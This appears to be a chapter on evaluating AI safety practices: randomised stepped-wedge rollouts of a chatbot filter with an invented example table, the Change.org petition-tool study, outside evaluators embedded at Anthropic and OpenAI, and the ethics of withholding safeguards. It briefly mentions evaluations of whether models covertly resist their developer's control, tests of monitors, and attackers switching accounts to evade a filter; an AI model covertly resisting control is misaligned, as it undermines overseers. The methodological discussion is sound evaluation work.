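Comparing patients by how fully their teams used the checklist creates a different bias. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, the odds of death fell by more than half from the level before the checklist among patients whose teams completed it, but rose by 57% among those whose teams did not. Skipping a new checklist should not make patients worse off than they were before it existed. Teams probably skipped it more often in the riskiest operations, such as emergencies, so part of the apparent benefit came from which patients got the full checklist.

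In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick object that many of the striking results come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, for instance, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but did not fall across the state. Haynes and Gawande accept that such hospitals may be the most capable of improving, but argue that even motivated teams need good tools.

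Their best evidence comes from Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by more than a third during a national programme that emphasised the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was only one part of the programme, so comparing these two groups cannot separate its effect from the effects of other changes to surgery.

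AI developers' compliance figures could have the same weakness as Ontario's. A company might truthfully report that every training run has a safety case, even if staff write the documents after deciding to proceed. Recording how often a safety case delayed, changed or stopped a run would be more informative.

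## Introducing a safety practice so that its effect can be measured

A developer can avoid many of these problems by planning the rollout of a safety practice so that it can measure the practice's effect. A new filter, for example, often reaches users in stages, so for weeks or months the users still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. If the developer chooses at random who gets the filter first, the rollout becomes an experiment, because any difference between the groups must come from the filter or from chance.

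### The stepped-wedge design

In a stepped-wedge design, all groups start without the practice and adopt it in random order until every group has it. The name comes from a 1980s trial of hepatitis B vaccine in The Gambia, where health workers added the vaccine to routine immunisation one area at a time, in random order.

The table shows invented incident rates per million requests for four groups of chatbot users. An asterisk marks periods when a group has a filter, which always lowers its rate by six.

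| Group, in the order drawn | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 16* | 20* | 19* | 23* |
| Second | 23 | 25 | 23* | 22* | 26* |
| Third | 18 | 20 | 24 | 17* | 21* |
| Fourth | 21 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 24* |

An evaluator who looked only at the first group would find almost no effect. Its rate was 20 before the filter and averaged 19.5 afterwards, because incidents were rising everywhere. Comparing it with the groups still waiting for the filter removes that rise from the estimate. Between periods 1 and 2, the first group's rate fell by 4 while the others' rose by 2, which gives an effect of −6. The second and third switches also give −6.

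By period 5 every group has the filter, so no untreated group remains to compare with the fourth group when it switches, and a cautious analyst would leave that switch out.

The random draw also provides a significance test. Four groups can switch in 24 orders, and the evaluator recalculates the effect for each order as if it were the real one. If the real order gives the largest fall, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. The placebo test for a synthetic control relies on the assumption that every unit was equally likely to stand out by chance, whereas here the draw guarantees it. With three groups the p-value could not go below 1/6, so a result at the 5% level needs at least four groups, and more would add power.

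A simpler option is to turn the filter on for a random half of accounts, then for the other half two months later. This gives far more units to compare, but an attacker with several accounts will soon find one without the filter. Randomising by organisation or region keeps more of this account-switching within the same group, but leaves fewer groups to compare.

A company can also randomise the order in which its own teams or projects adopt a practice. For example, OpenAI could have drawn lots to decide which research teams got its expanded monitoring first, or which small training runs needed a safety case first. This wouldn't work for a company-wide pause, which applies to every team at once.

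### Steps from plan to publication

1. Register the expected effect and the analysis in a public registry before the first group switches. The entry should name the main outcome, the groups, the method of the draw and the date on which the comparison ends.
2. Collect a baseline before announcing the practice, ideally for a full year so that it covers every season.
3. Keep the old incident definitions and capability tests running beside any new ones, so that the series can be joined later.
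4. Log each group's coverage every day, including any hours when the filter failed.
5. Keep the comparison group for the whole of a fixed period, long enough to detect the expected effect.
6. Publish the result, whatever it is. The registry shows readers which results are missing.

The fixed period matters because people are tempted to stop when the results look good. If a developer checks its results after each of five equal batches of data and declares an effect as soon as p drops below 5%, it will declare one about 14% of the time even when the practice does nothing.

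The evaluator should compare the groups as the draw assigned them, even if some users in the treated groups got around the filter. Moving those users to the comparison group would put the most determined attackers in it. The evaluator can then use the coverage log to estimate the filter's effect on the traffic it reached. If the filter reached 80% of the treated groups' traffic and their incidents fell by 20%, it prevented about 25% of incidents in the traffic it reached, assuming that all the traffic was equally risky and the filter had no effect on the rest.

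### What happened on Change.org

Outsiders can analyse a staggered rollout even when nobody designed it as an experiment. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison country in a preregistered difference-in-differences analysis. The researchers measured the effect of access to the tool because they could not reliably tell who had used it.

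The median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

The petitions did no better, though. The share that received at least one comment within 30 days, which was the main outcome, fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). This rules out more than a slight improvement, but it does not establish that the tool did harm.

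The number of people writing petitions stayed close to a forecast based on earlier data, which suggests that an influx of weaker writers did not hide a benefit. Corpus and colleagues also followed people who wrote two petitions. Among those who got the tool in between, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition. This is weak evidence against the tool, because the odds fell by 34% among people who had it both times.

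The more serious weakness is that Australia was the only comparison country in the main analysis. It held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the eleven-week period, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about and how many responded. An additional analysis using New Zealand and India gave consistent results, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day. A referendum could hardly explain why petitions elsewhere became about 50% longer, but it could plausibly shift the share of petitions with a comment by two or three percentage points.

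Change.org's own records may contain a better experiment. For 26 weeks before the full launch, the company ran A/B tests, which normally give a feature to a random selection of users. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude those weeks, and more than 82,000 petitions, because they did not know which users had access.

Before the tool arrived, a petition's length, vocabulary and reading level predicted how well it would do, so an evaluator might reasonably have used them as a substitute for success. Once software could produce those features with little effort, the relationship weakened or reversed. Blocked requests, completed evaluations and written safety cases are outputs of the same kind, so harm has to be the main outcome in the registration.

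### The data outsiders would need

The core data for a stepped-wedge study with four groups and five periods fit in a table of 20 rows. Each row gives the number of requests, the share the filter covered, and the number of incidents, broken down by when they happened and how they were detected. The evaluator also needs the record of the random draw that set the order of the groups, and a log of other changes, such as new models. None of this requires reading conversations, but checking the company's counts does.

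To help explain individual incidents, Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of agents' actions, changes to the agents' permissions, and who approved changes after release. They caution that logging user data raises privacy concerns. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, so two companies' near-miss counts may not be comparable.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations. The table summarises the companies' and evaluators' announcements.

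| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessors have |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in one risk report | Narrower, and publication needs approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and a planned test of monitors | For that run, saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
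| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developer's control | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", without published details |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what a study of a safety practice would require, because METR could publish a null result. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public.

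It is less clear whether METR could count incidents itself. NDTV's version of the Reuters story says customer data is off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions it only as one of the reasons for redaction. If METR cannot see customer data, it would have to trust Anthropic's totals for each group of users.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, in which OpenAI decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, who may explain publicly how the conditions limited their work.

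Critics compared these terms with the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

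The narrow subjects of the four assignments at OpenAI are a bigger obstacle to measuring a safety practice's effect than the missing Slack messages. None of the assignments is to estimate whether a practice reduced incidents. METR's assignment covers one training run, and however well OpenAI recorded it, there is no second run without the practice to compare it with.

One reason to give outside evaluators wider access is to get data on how widely a safety practice is applied. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, and gives the example of whether monitors cover every deployment. That coverage is the dose, or how much of the practice is in use, and outsiders cannot infer it from testing a finished model.

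### Withholding a safeguard

The obvious objection to a comparison group is that the developer knowingly leaves some people unprotected. If each group in the four-group example sends two million requests per period, the staggered rollout causes 72 more incidents than switching the filter on for everyone in period 2. Most people would probably accept 72 extra spam messages to find out whether the filter works, but nobody should accept 72 extra suicides.

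Whether the experiment causes those 72 incidents depends on how fast the developer could have extended the protection to everyone. OpenAI took about three months to extend its monitoring. If limited computing power or staff time forces a company to work in stages, somebody has to wait anyway. Choosing the order at random adds no delay, and everyone still gets the protection. But if the company could protect everyone tomorrow and waits only for the sake of the study, it has to justify the harm caused by the delay.

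Safeguards can also do harm, such as blocking defensive security work, and the groups still waiting for a safeguard avoid that harm. Before the study, nobody knows whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The same uncertainty usually justifies withholding a new drug from half of the patients in a trial. This justification weakens as evidence accumulates that the safeguard works. A developer can then compare a stricter filter with the current one, so that no group goes without protection.

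Stopping rules limit the harm further. The registration can require an independent reviewer to examine the results on set dates and end the wait if the filter is clearly working or if incidents in the waiting groups pass a stated limit. Each check adds another chance of a false positive, so repeated checks need a stricter threshold. With five checks, requiring p to be below about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. A stopping rule can respond only to incidents that have already been reported, so it works for spam, which users report within hours, but works badly for fraud that victims discover months later.

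Consent is harder to handle because the person harmed by a chatbot's malware is often not a user of the chatbot and never agreed to anything, so telling users about the experiment is not enough. Cornell University's review board decided that the main Change.org analysis, which examined public petitions after the fact, was not human subjects research. But a developer that randomly decides who gets a safeguard is intervening in people's lives, and should ask for an independent ethics review first.

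These answers are good enough for spam, petty fraud and minor policy violations, where the harm is limited, frequent and quick to surface. They fail for catastrophic risks. It would be unethical for a developer to remove the protection against biological weapons from a random quarter of its users, and the developer would learn little, because the likely result is no attack in any group. A stopping rule would come too late, since the first event could be the catastrophe. An epidemic would also spread from the group without the safeguard to the protected groups. For these risks, developers can run randomised tests in sealed environments, with hired testers playing the attackers, but such tests measure how often the safeguard stops a tester rather than how much harm it prevents.
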